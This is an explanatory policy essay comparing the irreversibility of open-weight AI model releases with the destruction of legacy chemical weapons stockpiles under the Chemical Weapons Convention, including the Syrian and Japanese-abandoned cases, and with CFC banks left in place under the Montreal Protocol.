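# Destroying existing stockpiles and the problem of AI model weights that cannot be recalled

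## What it takes to withdraw something that already exists

Some international agreements restrict a thing that people have already made in quantity. Negotiators have to deal with the legacy stock, which is whatever exists on the day the agreement takes effect, separately from anything people might make later. On 7 July 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997, confirmed that its members had destroyed the last chemical weapon in their declared stockpiles. Nobody could confirm the same of an AI model that its developer has published for download, because any number of people may hold a copy, no register lists them, and an inspector who sees one copy deleted learns nothing about the others.

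The OPCW's announcement covered only declared stockpiles. A declared stockpile is the part of a legacy stock that a state has reported under a treaty, and inspectors can confirm the destruction of that part only. More than three years after the announcement, the OPCW confirmed that Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency, described the weapons that Syria and the inspectors were working to destroy as "previously undeclared".

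### Model weights, and what a download hands over

An AI model that writes text or computer code consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. The model is a neural network, with nodes arranged in layers, and each weight sets how strongly one node acts on another. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that training adjusts the weights repeatedly in response to examples. The weights therefore capture what the model has learned, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it. With the matching software, they are enough to run the model.

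Even a very large model's weights are easy to carry. In October 2026 the French developer Mistral put the weights of its Large 4 model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The model has a trillion parameters, the numbers set by training (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). At two bytes per number, a common storage format, they take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Finding the right numbers is the expensive part. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a person who downloads weights gets the result of that kind of spending without repeating it.

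A developer can also let people use a model without giving them the weights. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls or contracts for, and users reach it over a network, either through an application such as a chatbot or through an API, which lets other software send it requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the weights.

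An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, though definitions differ slightly on what else must be released. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) requires the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the numbered pieces a model works on), a full account of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it on any input. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the governance organisation Concordia AI, requires only the weights. This looser definition would also cover a model whose developer published the weights but left others to write the software needed to run it.

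People often call these models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Someone who downloads such a model can run and change it, but cannot retrace its training.

The developer of a hosted model can watch how people use it, limit the rate of requests, cut off a user, investigate abuse, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes through these powers and concludes that the developer loses each of them over any copy that someone has downloaded. The person with the copy can train it for a new purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper machines, combine it with another model and pass on the result.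 A model made by modifying, compressing or merging published weights is called a derivative model, and the original developer may never learn that it exists.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) arranges forms of access on a scale from internal company use to unrestricted release of weights, data and code. According to the paper, developers can revoke any form of hosted access, but they lose that ability once the weights can be downloaded, however restrictive the licence.

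People also have ordinary reasons to want a copy of a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues mention adapting models to minority languages, studying them for flaws, and keeping sensitive data on one's own machine. An agreement on published weights would therefore affect many holders who have done nothing wrong and would rather keep their copies.

Recall means ending everyone's ability to use something already distributed. Removing a model from a download site only stops further distribution from that site, and existing copies still work.

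### Five ways to treat a legacy stock

The most thorough way to withdraw an existing stock is to destroy it, and a treaty has to define what counts as destruction. The OPCW's Verification Annex, which contains the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules, defines it as converting the chemical "in an essentially irreversible way" into a form unsuitable for making weapons, and making the munition permanently unusable. Each state chooses its own process, but it may not dump the weapons in water, bury them on land or burn them in open pits. It must also use facilities designed for the job, and run them so that inspectors can verify the result.

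A treaty can instead require a state to keep the stock in secure storage. The same annex requires a state to secure its storage sites and to let nothing leave them except for destruction. Inspectors attach seals that show whether anyone has removed something. Staff may carry out standard maintenance on the weapons but may not replace the chemical agent or the munition bodies, so the state cannot improve the stock before destroying it. Storage under the Convention is temporary, but in other settings it might be the final arrangement, and someone would then have to monitor the stock for as long as it exists.

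When a stock gets used up over time, an agreement can stop new supply and let owners keep using what they have until it breaks, leaks away or runs out, as with the gas in a refrigerator bought before a ban. Owners do not have to give anything up, and governments spend little at the start. This works for stocks whose continued use is tolerable, but poorly for those that cause harm as they are used up.

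Exemption leaves some or all of the stock outside the main rule. A treaty can permit retention, which means keeping a small part of the stock for research or training. A law or treaty can also let things made or released before a certain date stay lawful, or place lighter duties on them. The provision that sets out how these older things are treated is called a legacy clause. An agreement can also set different rules for different parts of one legacy stock. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* has separate rules for old and abandoned chemical weapons and for the stockpiles that states still held.

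The remaining option is to leave the stock where it is and try to reduce the harm it can do by strengthening whatever it might be used against. Bengio and colleagues define resilience as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. One of their examples is screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that a supplier can spot a dangerous sequence before making it. This screening works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a textbook, a hosted model or a downloaded one.

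All five rules apply to existing stock. A production control stops new supply but leaves that stock alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers both, with Article IV for the weapons and Article V for the factories. A state that destroyed its weapons but kept its factories could make more, and closing the factories alone would leave the existing weapons in place. The OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, the annex on factories, requires a state to report where each plant is and which companies have operated it since 1946.

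*The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) treats monitoring stored pits (the fissile cores of warheads), destroying pits and ending pit production as separate steps.

For AI models, "production" could mean training a new model, publishing a private one, or copying a file that is already public. A ban on training or publishing resembles a ban on a factory, because it applies to an identifiable developer doing something new. Copying needs no factory, because any computer that can store the file can make another copy.

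### Six questions about a stock

Which of these treatments will work depends on the stock, and six questions bring out the differences from case to case.

Counting a stockpile requires a unit, which can take some work to settle. For chemical weapons, the OPCW's annex calls for the total quantity of each chemical and, for each form of storage, the type, size, number of items and weight of the fill. Binary weapons, which mix two less dangerous components into a poison, are counted by the tonnage of poison their key component would yield if the reaction were perfect. For published model weights, somebody would have to decide whether a compressed or fine-tuned derivative is the same item as the original.

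A count also gives inspectors a baseline. In *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, Muti, Christopher and Stott (2023) argue that early knowledge of what a state holds later helps inspectors tell innocent discrepancies in old records from signs of concealment.

*Can it be located?* A manufacturer's sales records may show how many units left the factory but not where they are now. The Convention requires states to declare the name and geographical coordinates of each storage site and provide a diagram showing the bunkers, so inspectors can go there and compare the declaration with what they see.

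Destroying 90 per cent of a stockpile leaves a tenth of the danger if the danger is proportional to the quantity, but it may leave nearly all of the danger if a single surviving item can supply everyone who wants one. The difference matters because treaties often proceed in stages. The Convention required states to destroy set percentages of their most dangerous weapons by set years, and such a timetable makes sense only where each stage lowers the threat. In intermediate cases, scarcity can put an item out of reach of casual users but not determined ones.

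Destroying a stockpile improves safety more when replacing it would be slow, expensive and hard to hide. Mayhew and colleagues divide a nuclear weapons capability into fissile material, delivery vehicles, and the infrastructure and people behind the weapons. Disarming states can dispose of material and dismantle institutions, but they consider it virtually impossible to eliminate the underlying knowledge. Model weights are trivial to copy as long as one file survives, but if every copy were gone, making an equivalent model would require training one again, at whatever that costs by then.

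Physical stockpiles decay. Metal corrodes, explosives become unstable, and gas leaks out of old pipes. Decay can remove part of a stockpile without anyone destroying it, but it can also make the rest more dangerous to handle, and the leaks themselves can cause harm. A digital file does not wear out as long as someone keeps copying it to working hardware. A model can become obsolete, and people may stop using it because a better one has appeared, but it can still do everything it could do on the day of its release.

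*Who holds it?* Treaties bind states. A government that signs one can order the destruction of stock in its own military depots, but it can reach stock held by companies and households only through domestic law, and only so far as officials can find the holders and persuade or compel them. Some holders may also be unable to use what they have. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so many more people may have the files than can do much with them.

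### Two meanings of "irreversible"

Writers on disarmament and writers on AI both use this word, and they apply it to opposite events.

In disarmament, "irreversible" describes destruction after which the item cannot be restored, though somebody may be able to make another. Mayhew and colleagues report that experts widely agree no nuclear disarmament is truly irreversible in purely technical terms, because a state willing to bear the costs can rebuild. Specialists therefore treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. A 2023 background paper from Wilton Park, a British forum for policy discussions, quotes a 2011 definition by VERTIC, a research organisation that works on treaty verification: irreversibility is "the costs and difficulty of reversal."

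Muti and colleagues consider one disarmament step more irreversible than another if undoing it takes more time and more resources. Diluting highly enriched uranium to a lower grade is therefore more irreversible than storing it under seal, even though both put the material out of use for the moment. They also distinguish a single step from the whole programme. Sealed storage is easy to undo on its own, but if a state has also dismantled its enrichment machinery and removed the plant that turns uranium into metal, it must reverse several steps to get its weapons back. Each reversal takes time and gives inspectors another chance to notice.

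In writing on AI, "irreversible" describes the release of a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues call open-weight releases irreversible because nobody can gather the copies in once the public has downloaded them. Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any later date but cannot close it again. Disarmament negotiators try to achieve irreversibility, at considerable expense, and never fully do, whereas publishing weights is irreversible from the day of release, at no expense and whether or not anyone wanted it to be.

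## Chemical weapons: the declared stockpiles destroyed between 1997 and 2023

Eight states declared stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention after it took effect in April 1997: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. The OPCW's public documents refer to South Korea only as "a State Party". Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, together more than nine-tenths of the total. Albania finished destroying its stockpile in 2007, South Korea in 2008 and India in 2009. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and everything it declared had been destroyed by early 2016. Russia finished on 27 September 2017, and Libya and Iraq early the next year. The United States destroyed its last munition on 7 July 2023 at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky. By then, according to the OPCW, inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304.34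 tonnes.

### From declaration to certificate

The Convention's Verification Annex, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, sets out the procedure. A state must first declare its filled weapons, storage sites, empty munitions and specialised equipment, along with any year since 1946 in which it sent or received more than a tonne of a given chemical weapon. Inspectors can compare two states' accounts of the same shipment. For transfers before 1970, a state may report whatever records survive and explain why they are incomplete.

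Inspectors go to the storage sites promptly after the declaration arrives and check it against what they find. They choose whether to count everything on the site, everything in certain bunkers, or every item of a certain type. They may enter any part of the site and examine any container, and they can select individual munitions for sampling and attach tags that reveal tampering. Seals secure the stock during the count. From then until the last weapon has left for destruction, the inspectors monitor the site with instruments and return for further inspections, with 48 hours' notice and at times the state cannot predict.

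The state also submits a general plan for the whole programme, with a yearly schedule, a list of plants, safety and emission standards, and a cost estimate. It submits a more detailed plan at least 60 days before each year's work begins. For every plant, the state provides engineering drawings, operating temperatures and flow rates, manuals and environmental permits, and describes where the inspectors will live.

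The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, then complete an inspection plan for the plant at least 270 days before destruction begins and visit the plant at least 240 days before. The Executive Council, a smaller body of elected member states, should finish reviewing the plan 180 days before, and inspectors get access to install and test their equipment at least 60 days before. A state that wants to start in January therefore needs to document its plant thoroughly by the previous spring.

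Once destruction starts, inspectors may be present throughout. The state tells them at least four hours before each shipment leaves storage, and they check what arrives against what left. They watch the process, take samples, examine the resulting chemical and confirm that the metal parts have been mutilated. At the end of each active phase, they count what remains.

The last step is certification, in which the state reports how much it has destroyed and the Secretariat confirms the report. When a storage site is empty, the Secretariat confirms that too and removes its instruments.

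The Convention handles undeclared weapons separately, through challenge inspections, which let one member state demand a search of any site in another. No member had requested one by the time the last declared stockpile was destroyed.

### The deadlines and the states that missed them

The annex divides weapons into three categories. Category 1 covers weapons based on the chemicals in Schedule 1, the treaty's list of the most dangerous substances with the fewest peaceful uses. Category 2 covers weapons based on any other chemical, and Category 3 covers empty munitions and specialised equipment. States had to destroy Categories 2 and 3 in equal yearly steps within five years.

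States had longer to destroy their Category 1 weapons. They had to destroy at least 1 per cent within three years of the treaty's entry into force, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and all of them within ten, which for the original members meant April 2007. The first deadline mainly established that a state had a working destruction plant.

Setting destruction targets as percentages also addressed the worry about disarming before a rival. Suppose one state holds 40,000 tonnes and its rival holds 1,000. If both destroy 45 per cent, they give up equal shares, and the gap between them shrinks from 39,000 tonnes to 21,450. The annex calls this "levelling out".

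A state that expected to miss an intermediate deadline could ask for more time, but it still had to reach the next cumulative total on schedule. The treaty allowed one longer extension of the final deadline, to no later than 29 April 2012, 15 years after entry into force. A state had to apply before the end of the ninth year, and during the extension it had to report on its progress every 90 days.

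Russia was short of money, opened its first destruction plant only at the end of 2002, and missed the deadline for destroying 1 per cent of its stockpile by about three years. Russia and the United States both obtained the full extension to 2012 but missed it. By then the United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of its stockpile and Russia a little over 60 per cent. Libya also missed the 2012 deadline, after a civil war interrupted its work.

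The treaty did not provide for a further extension. Its members could have treated the delay as a violation and suspended the late states' rights under Article XII. Instead, in December 2011, with only Iran voting against, they decided that the late states should finish as soon as possible, publish their planned completion dates and accept extra reporting and visits.

That was probably sensible, because both large holders were destroying weapons in front of inspectors and a penalty might have led them to stop. But it also made the treaty's firmest deadline negotiable for the states that mattered most. The landmine treaty, which took effect two years after the Convention, gave its members only four years to destroy their stockpiles.

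### Why destruction took decades

American planners had expected a much quicker job. Congress ordered the destruction of the old stockpile in 1985, twelve years before the Convention took effect. The Army was to finish by 1994 at an estimated cost of under $2 billion, but the programme cost about $40 billion.

The US stockpile was spread across nine sites, eight in the continental United States and one on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. Congress barred the Army from moving chemical weapons across state lines, partly because people along the routes objected, so each site needed its own destruction plant.

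The Army preferred to incinerate the weapons. Machines took the munitions apart and drained them, and furnaces burned the chemical agent, the explosives and the contaminated metal. People living near several of the sites feared that the smokestacks would release traces of the agent. Campaigners in Kentucky were especially persistent, and in 1996 Congress held back construction money for the plants in Kentucky and Colorado and told the Defense Department to test alternatives. The department eventually chose neutralisation for both plants. This process breaks down the agent in hot water or a caustic solution and leaves a large volume of less toxic liquid that needs further treatment.

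Five of the nine sites used incineration, and all five had finished by early 2012. The Colorado plant did not start until 2015, and the Kentucky plant started in 2019. It therefore took eleven more years to finish destroying the last tenth of the American stockpile. Nearby residents got a method they accepted, but some of the weapons stayed in storage for two more decades, which had its own dangers.

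Old munitions leak, and rockets filled with nerve agent were a particular problem because each held propellant and an explosive charge alongside the agent. Corroded shells could also jam the machines meant to dismantle them. The two later plants added sealed chambers that could destroy such munitions whole.

Russia also relied mainly on neutralisation, at seven sites, and the United States and other governments paid part of the bill.

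VOA's *A Milestone Reached in Chemical Weapons*, an editorial giving the US government's view, describes the American effort as a technological challenge that took more than 30 years. That figure does not include disposing of the leftover waste. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), Fernando Arias, then head of the organisation, reported that inspectors had visited Blue Grass and its associated facilities four times that year to check the waste disposal. The last visit was in October 2025, more than two years after the final munition was destroyed.

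### Weapons already buried, dumped or left behind

Under Articles III and IV of the Convention, a state does not have to declare or destroy chemical weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1 January 1977, as long as they stay buried, or that it dumped at sea before 1 January 1985. Some rules for AI contain a similar legacy clause for models already published.

The exemption for weapons buried on land or dumped at sea before the cut-off dates covers a great deal of material. After 1945, Allied and Soviet forces sank captured German chemical munitions in the Baltic and the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and the US Army dumped its own weapons off the American coast until 1970. Records of what was dumped where are poor, and raising corroded shells from the seabed can be more dangerous than leaving them, so negotiators settled for leaving them. They finished the treaty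 text in 1992, well after both cut-off dates, so no state could avoid destroying its stock by hurriedly burying it. If someone digs up an exempt weapon on land, it loses its exemption.

The Convention has separate rules for old chemical weapons, which are those made before 1925 and those made between 1925 and 1946 that have decayed too far to use. Once inspectors have confirmed that a shell dates from before 1925, the state may dispose of it as toxic waste under its own laws. Farmers and builders in Europe still find chemical shells from the First World War. In the year to November 2025, the OPCW inspected sites holding old chemical weapons in Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

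Abandoned chemical weapons are those that one state left on another's territory after 1 January 1925 without its consent. The state that left them must pay for their destruction and provide the experts and equipment, while the state where they lie must cooperate. This rule assigns responsibility for a legacy stock unusually clearly, but it has been hard to carry out.

### Japan's abandoned weapons in China

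At the end of the Second World War, Japanese forces left chemical munitions at many places in China, especially in the north-east. The two governments agreed in 1999 that Japan would supply the money, technology and experts to destroy them, according to the news site Rappler. They first planned to finish by 2007, then moved the date to 2012. Japan later aimed to finish work at Haerbaling in Jilin province, the largest burial site, by 2022.

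The OPCW (2017) reported that by May 2017 searchers had found about 56,000 items at more than 90 locations, and inspectors had verified the destruction of about 46,000. Those figures did not include an estimated 330,000 items still buried at Haerbaling. Workers there destroy the munitions in sealed detonation chambers. They stopped in early 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and resumed in May 2021. Japan's progress report to the OPCW (2024) gave the total destroyed at the site as 56,480.

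By 17 October 2025, workers had recovered 170,762 items across China and destroyed 133,659 of them, or 78 per cent, according to the OPCW. If the 2017 estimate for Haerbaling was roughly right, the destroyed items make up only about a third of the total. Nobody knows how many burial sites remain to be found.

The current plan runs to the end of 2027. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs states that it covers weapons in and around Haerbaling declared to the OPCW by 31 December 2022. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the same two dates for weapons in storehouses elsewhere in China. The target therefore excludes a shell found at a new site in 2026, and Japan could meet the deadline while other weapons remain undiscovered.

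Japan may not meet the deadline. *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the Chinese delegation told a meeting in The Hague on 25 November 2026 that Japan had missed four deadlines and might miss a fifth. The delegation also complained that Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22 per cent from 2025. It wants Japan to provide accurate information about burial sites and take responsibility for contaminated soil and water. Xinhua is the Chinese state news agency, and its report gives China's side of a dispute that is partly about wartime history. A year earlier, Arias had commended both countries for their commitment.

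The work is also dangerous. Xinhua's *Japanese abandoned WWII chemical weapons continue to threaten public security in China* (2026) reported in August that a leak in Jilin had contaminated two Japanese workers. Later that month, the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, began a visit to Haerbaling and two other places in the province with diplomats from 12 countries, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026* (2026). More money would probably speed up the work, but the locations of the remaining shells would still be unknown.

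### Syria and the limits of a declaration

Syria completed the destruction procedure on paper but hid part of its stock. It joined the Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, a month after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships carried out of the country in 2014. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals removed that year have been destroyed, along with all 27 declared production facilities.

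Inspectors did not believe Syria's declaration. From 2014 onwards they reported 26 outstanding issues with it, where the documents, samples and Syrian explanations were inconsistent. By May 2026 they had resolved seven. The other 19 involved what the OPCW called "large quantities of potentially undeclared and/or unverified" agents and munitions.

This went on for more than a decade because the inspectors could show that Syria's account was wrong but not where the missing weapons were. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had and settle the open issues, and Syria did neither. The members suspended some of its rights in April 2021, including its vote, but the missing weapons still did not turn up.

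The Assad government fell on 8 December 2024, and the new authorities let the inspectors in. Arias told the members in November 2025 that recent visits had confirmed that the old government "continuously but unsuccessfully tried to mislead" the OPCW. Inspectors had doubted the declaration all along, but the concealment still kept weapons from them for eleven years.

Syria declared 26 locations, but the OPCW has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 places. At one site they found decaying barrels buried in the soil, and laboratories detected two chemical warfare agents in samples from the barrels. At another, near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after someone reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) reported that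 it had begun reassessing the whole programme, with a complete inventory of its sites, equipment and munitions, which Syria's 2013 declaration should have provided.

The largest find came in May 2026, at undeclared sites in the northern coastal and central regions. The OPCW reported dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, and thousands of pages of documents. Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, an article for the Syrian Network for Human Rights, puts the number of munitions at more than 70 and calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. According to a UN summary, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used in the Ghouta attack, which had led to Syria's disarmament.

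With a cooperative government, the rest of the procedure went quickly. Syria added 42 of the bombs to its declaration, and inspectors verified their destruction in August, three months after the discovery. Dallafior told the members on 24 November that this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014 (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). In early November, her staff had identified what they believe to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons. By then Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*), up from the 60,000 pages its representative had mentioned in June.

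In October 2025 the Executive Council also changed one of the rules for Syria. In exceptional cases, the Syrian authorities may now destroy weapons where they find them, if the weapons are too hazardous to store or move. Inspectors must still verify that the destruction is irreversible. The method must protect people and the environment, and it must preserve any evidence of past use, because the munitions may help identify who carried out the attacks.

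In July 2026 OPCW members restored Syria's rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Less than two months earlier, the OPCW had recorded that Syria had not completed any of the measures the Council demanded in 2020. The members in effect rewarded cooperation before they had a complete account.

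Inspectors may never have a fully accurate declaration of Syria's chemical weapons. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today that he does not believe a declaration can be 100 per cent accurate (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). After Assad fell, Israel bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites to keep their contents from what its foreign minister called "radicals". The bombing may have destroyed weapons, but inspectors cannot count weapons destroyed that way. Inspectors also had to leave Syria in March 2026 because of the US and Israeli war with Iran, and did not return for weeks. Syria lacks the means to do the work alone, and the OPCW depends on voluntary contributions for most of its costs there.

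Governments disagree about how much is left to find. France told the Security Council that the discoveries were only beginning to reveal the extent of the hidden programme. China wanted the matter settled quickly so that Syria could spend its resources on rebuilding. Russia, Assad's former ally, questioned the findings and asked for further checks. The number of unresolved issues and unvisited sites supports the French view, though many of those sites may turn out to be empty.

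### How good a model it is

The OPCW calls the Convention the most successful treaty ever to eliminate a class of weapons of mass destruction. In 2023, William LaPlante, a US defence official, made the narrower claim that an international body had for the first time verified the destruction of "an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction".

LaPlante's version is well supported. Inspectors watched the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes, and nobody can use those weapons now. The OPCW's broader claim is weaker, because of Syria and because four countries (Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan) were still outside the treaty in November 2025. There are also doubts about Russia, which the US government accuses of using Novichok nerve agents twice against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. He was first poisoned in 2020, three years after Russia finished destroying its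 declared stock. If the accusation is true, Russia either kept some undeclared weapons or made more.

Still, a partly hidden stockpile is much less dangerous than a whole one. The munitions found in Syria so far are few compared with the 1,300 tonnes that left the country in 2014, and a chemical shell can be fired only once. Assad's forces kept enough to go on killing people, but not enough to use chemical weapons on the scale their full stockpile would have allowed. The Convention reduced the danger roughly in proportion to the tonnage destroyed, even where its members cheated.

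Destroying the declared stockpiles was easier because only eight states held them, and no treaty body had to look for private owners. Two of those governments controlled nearly all of the weapons and had already agreed with each other in 1990 to make deep cuts.

The weapons were also large and easy to count. A bunker full of artillery shells takes months to empty, and trucks leaving it are visible. Inspectors could tag a munition, follow it to the plant and examine the scrap. The same organisation, with the same powers, has made far slower progress where weapons were scattered and nobody had a list of them, as in China.

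The owners' willingness to disarm may have mattered most. By the 1980s the US Army regarded much of its stockpile as obsolete, and Congress had ordered its destruction long before any treaty required it. Russia had inherited a huge stockpile that it could not afford to guard properly. Both countries wanted to get rid of their weapons and needed a way to do it that the other could check. Assad valued his weapons and joined the treaty only to avoid an attack. He gave up the part he could not plausibly deny having and kept some of the rest. The destruction record is therefore mostly evidence of what happens when owners are willing to disarm, and is a much weaker guide to how unwilling owners would behave.

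The knowledge of how to make chemical weapons survived the destruction of the stockpiles, and the Convention has no way to destroy it. A religious group in Japan had made sarin and killed people with it in 1994 and 1995, before the Convention took effect. The chemical industry also survived, because the modern economy depends on it and many of its products and machines have both peaceful and military uses. The Convention also allows each state to keep up to a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes.

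Members deal with these remainders through continuing inspection. Companies report what they do with listed chemicals, and the OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for 2025, 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Members also need to update the lists. After a Novichok attack in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, they added agents of that type to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020.

National governments have to do much of the enforcement, because a treaty does not bind a company or a private person until a government passes a law. In November 2025, 131 of the 193 members had comprehensive legislation, and the other 62 had partial legislation or none. Arias also warned that fentanyl and similar drugs, which can incapacitate or kill when released into the air, are becoming quicker, easier and cheaper to make. He described this as a threat to the verification system.

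Inspections on this scale need steady funding, and the OPCW does not always get it. Many members paid their 2025 contributions late, and in October the organisation used up its reserve fund, which covers about five weeks of work at most.

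## CFCs in old equipment: production stopped, the gas left in place

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic gases that do not burn, are hardly toxic and react with almost nothing at ground level. Manufacturers began putting them in refrigerators around 1930, and later in air conditioners, spray cans, cleaning solvents and plastic foam. Because the gases are stable, they drift up intact to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which absorbs much of the ultraviolet light before it reaches the ground.

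Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer, and every country has since ratified it. In November 2026 Meg Seki, who heads the treaty's staff, told members that they had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That percentage measures new supply, and the treaty never required anyone to give up the gas already inside refrigerators and walls. Most of that gas has stayed in place until it leaked.

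### How the gas built up

A bank is the amount of a chemical that has been produced but remains in equipment, foam or storage and has not reached the air. In the 1970s CFC banks were small relative to production, because most of the gas went into spray cans, solvents and sprayed foam and escaped almost at once. Those uses ended first, which left refrigeration, air conditioning and insulation, where manufacturers wanted to keep the gas in. Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts* that in the 1990s up to 90 per cent of new CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main types, went into banks.

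CFC-12 is mostly found in cooling systems, while CFC-11 is mostly held in the tiny insulating bubbles of closed-cell foam, where it can stay as long as the building or refrigerator door lasts. This affects how fast each gas escapes. Lickley, Daniel and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks*, use earlier estimates that spray cans and similar products lose all their gas within two years, that refrigeration systems with joints and valves lose 10 to 20 per cent a year, and that some foams lose as little as 2 per cent a year.

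### What the treaty counts

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of CFCs, and its first article gives both terms technical definitions. Production is the amount a country makes, minus the amount it destroys by approved methods and the amount it uses up entirely as feedstock, meaning raw material for other chemicals. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 10 and exports 40 has consumed 70 tonnes, whether the gas goes into refrigerators or sits in a warehouse. Leaks from existing equipment, such as supermarket freezers, don't count toward either figure.

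The same article's definition of a controlled substance excludes gas inside a manufactured product, unless the product is just a container for transporting or storing it. The definition therefore covers CFC-12 in a cylinder but not in a refrigerator. Developed countries had to end CFC production and consumption by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with small exceptions, and a country could meet its deadline while every old refrigerator was still running.

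Members may choose to destroy banked gas. They keep a list of approved technologies, which must destroy at least 99.99 per cent of what goes in, and at their November 2026 meeting they added one that uses a steam plasma arc. Some national laws also require recovery. In the US, technicians must capture refrigerant before they service or scrap a machine, and the European Union and Japan have similar requirements.

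Negotiators understandably chose to control production, which involved a fairly small number of chemical companies that governments could name and inspect. A duty to hand over the gas would have applied to hundreds of millions of households, shops and building owners, many of whom did not know they had any.

### Measuring a bank that nobody has listed

Owners don't report how much CFC their refrigerators contain, so scientists have to infer the size of a bank. One method uses monitoring stations that measure how much CFC the atmosphere holds each year. Scientists know roughly how fast sunlight destroys the gas, so they can work out how much must have been emitted to produce the measured level. They then subtract all the emissions since production began from all the production that companies and governments have reported, and the remainder should be the bank.

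The bank is hard to estimate because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose the world has produced 100 units and emitted 90, leaving a bank of 10. If producers actually made 105 units, the bank is 15, so a 5 per cent error in production changes the bank by 50 per cent. Lickley and colleagues found almost exactly this sensitivity in the real figures for CFC-11. The assumed lifetime of the gas in the air matters just as much. A lifetime of 45 years implies that the CFC-11 bank was empty by 2010, while a set of lifetimes averaging 63 years implies lower past emissions and a bank of close to a million tonnes in that year.

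The other traditional method starts from sales. Analysts tally how much gas went into each kind of product and assign each kind a leak rate. Each year's bank is the previous year's bank minus what leaked, plus any new production that did not escape immediately. This method does not depend on a small difference between large numbers, but it relies on reported sales and on leak rates that few people have measured. Analysts traditionally used the atmospheric record only as a rough check. For years, this method produced much larger estimates of the bank than the atmospheric method did.

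Lickley and colleagues combined the two using Bayesian statistics, a way of revising an initial estimate in light of evidence. They began with a plausible range for each uncertain quantity, such as production or the leak rate of foam, and simulated the emissions each combination would have caused over time. They then gave more weight to the combinations whose emissions matched those inferred from atmospheric measurements. A combination of high production and fast leaks might fit the sales records but receive little weight because it implies more gas than the atmosphere contains.

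The result was close to the sales-based estimates but somewhat higher. Companies had probably made about 13 per cent more CFC-11 between 1955 and 2016 than earlier scientific assessments assumed. A substantial bank of CFC-12 also remained, although the Protocol's 2018 assessment had concluded that it was exhausted. The extra CFC-11 emissions after 2012 imply that illegal production had added perhaps 140,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 bank in new foam.

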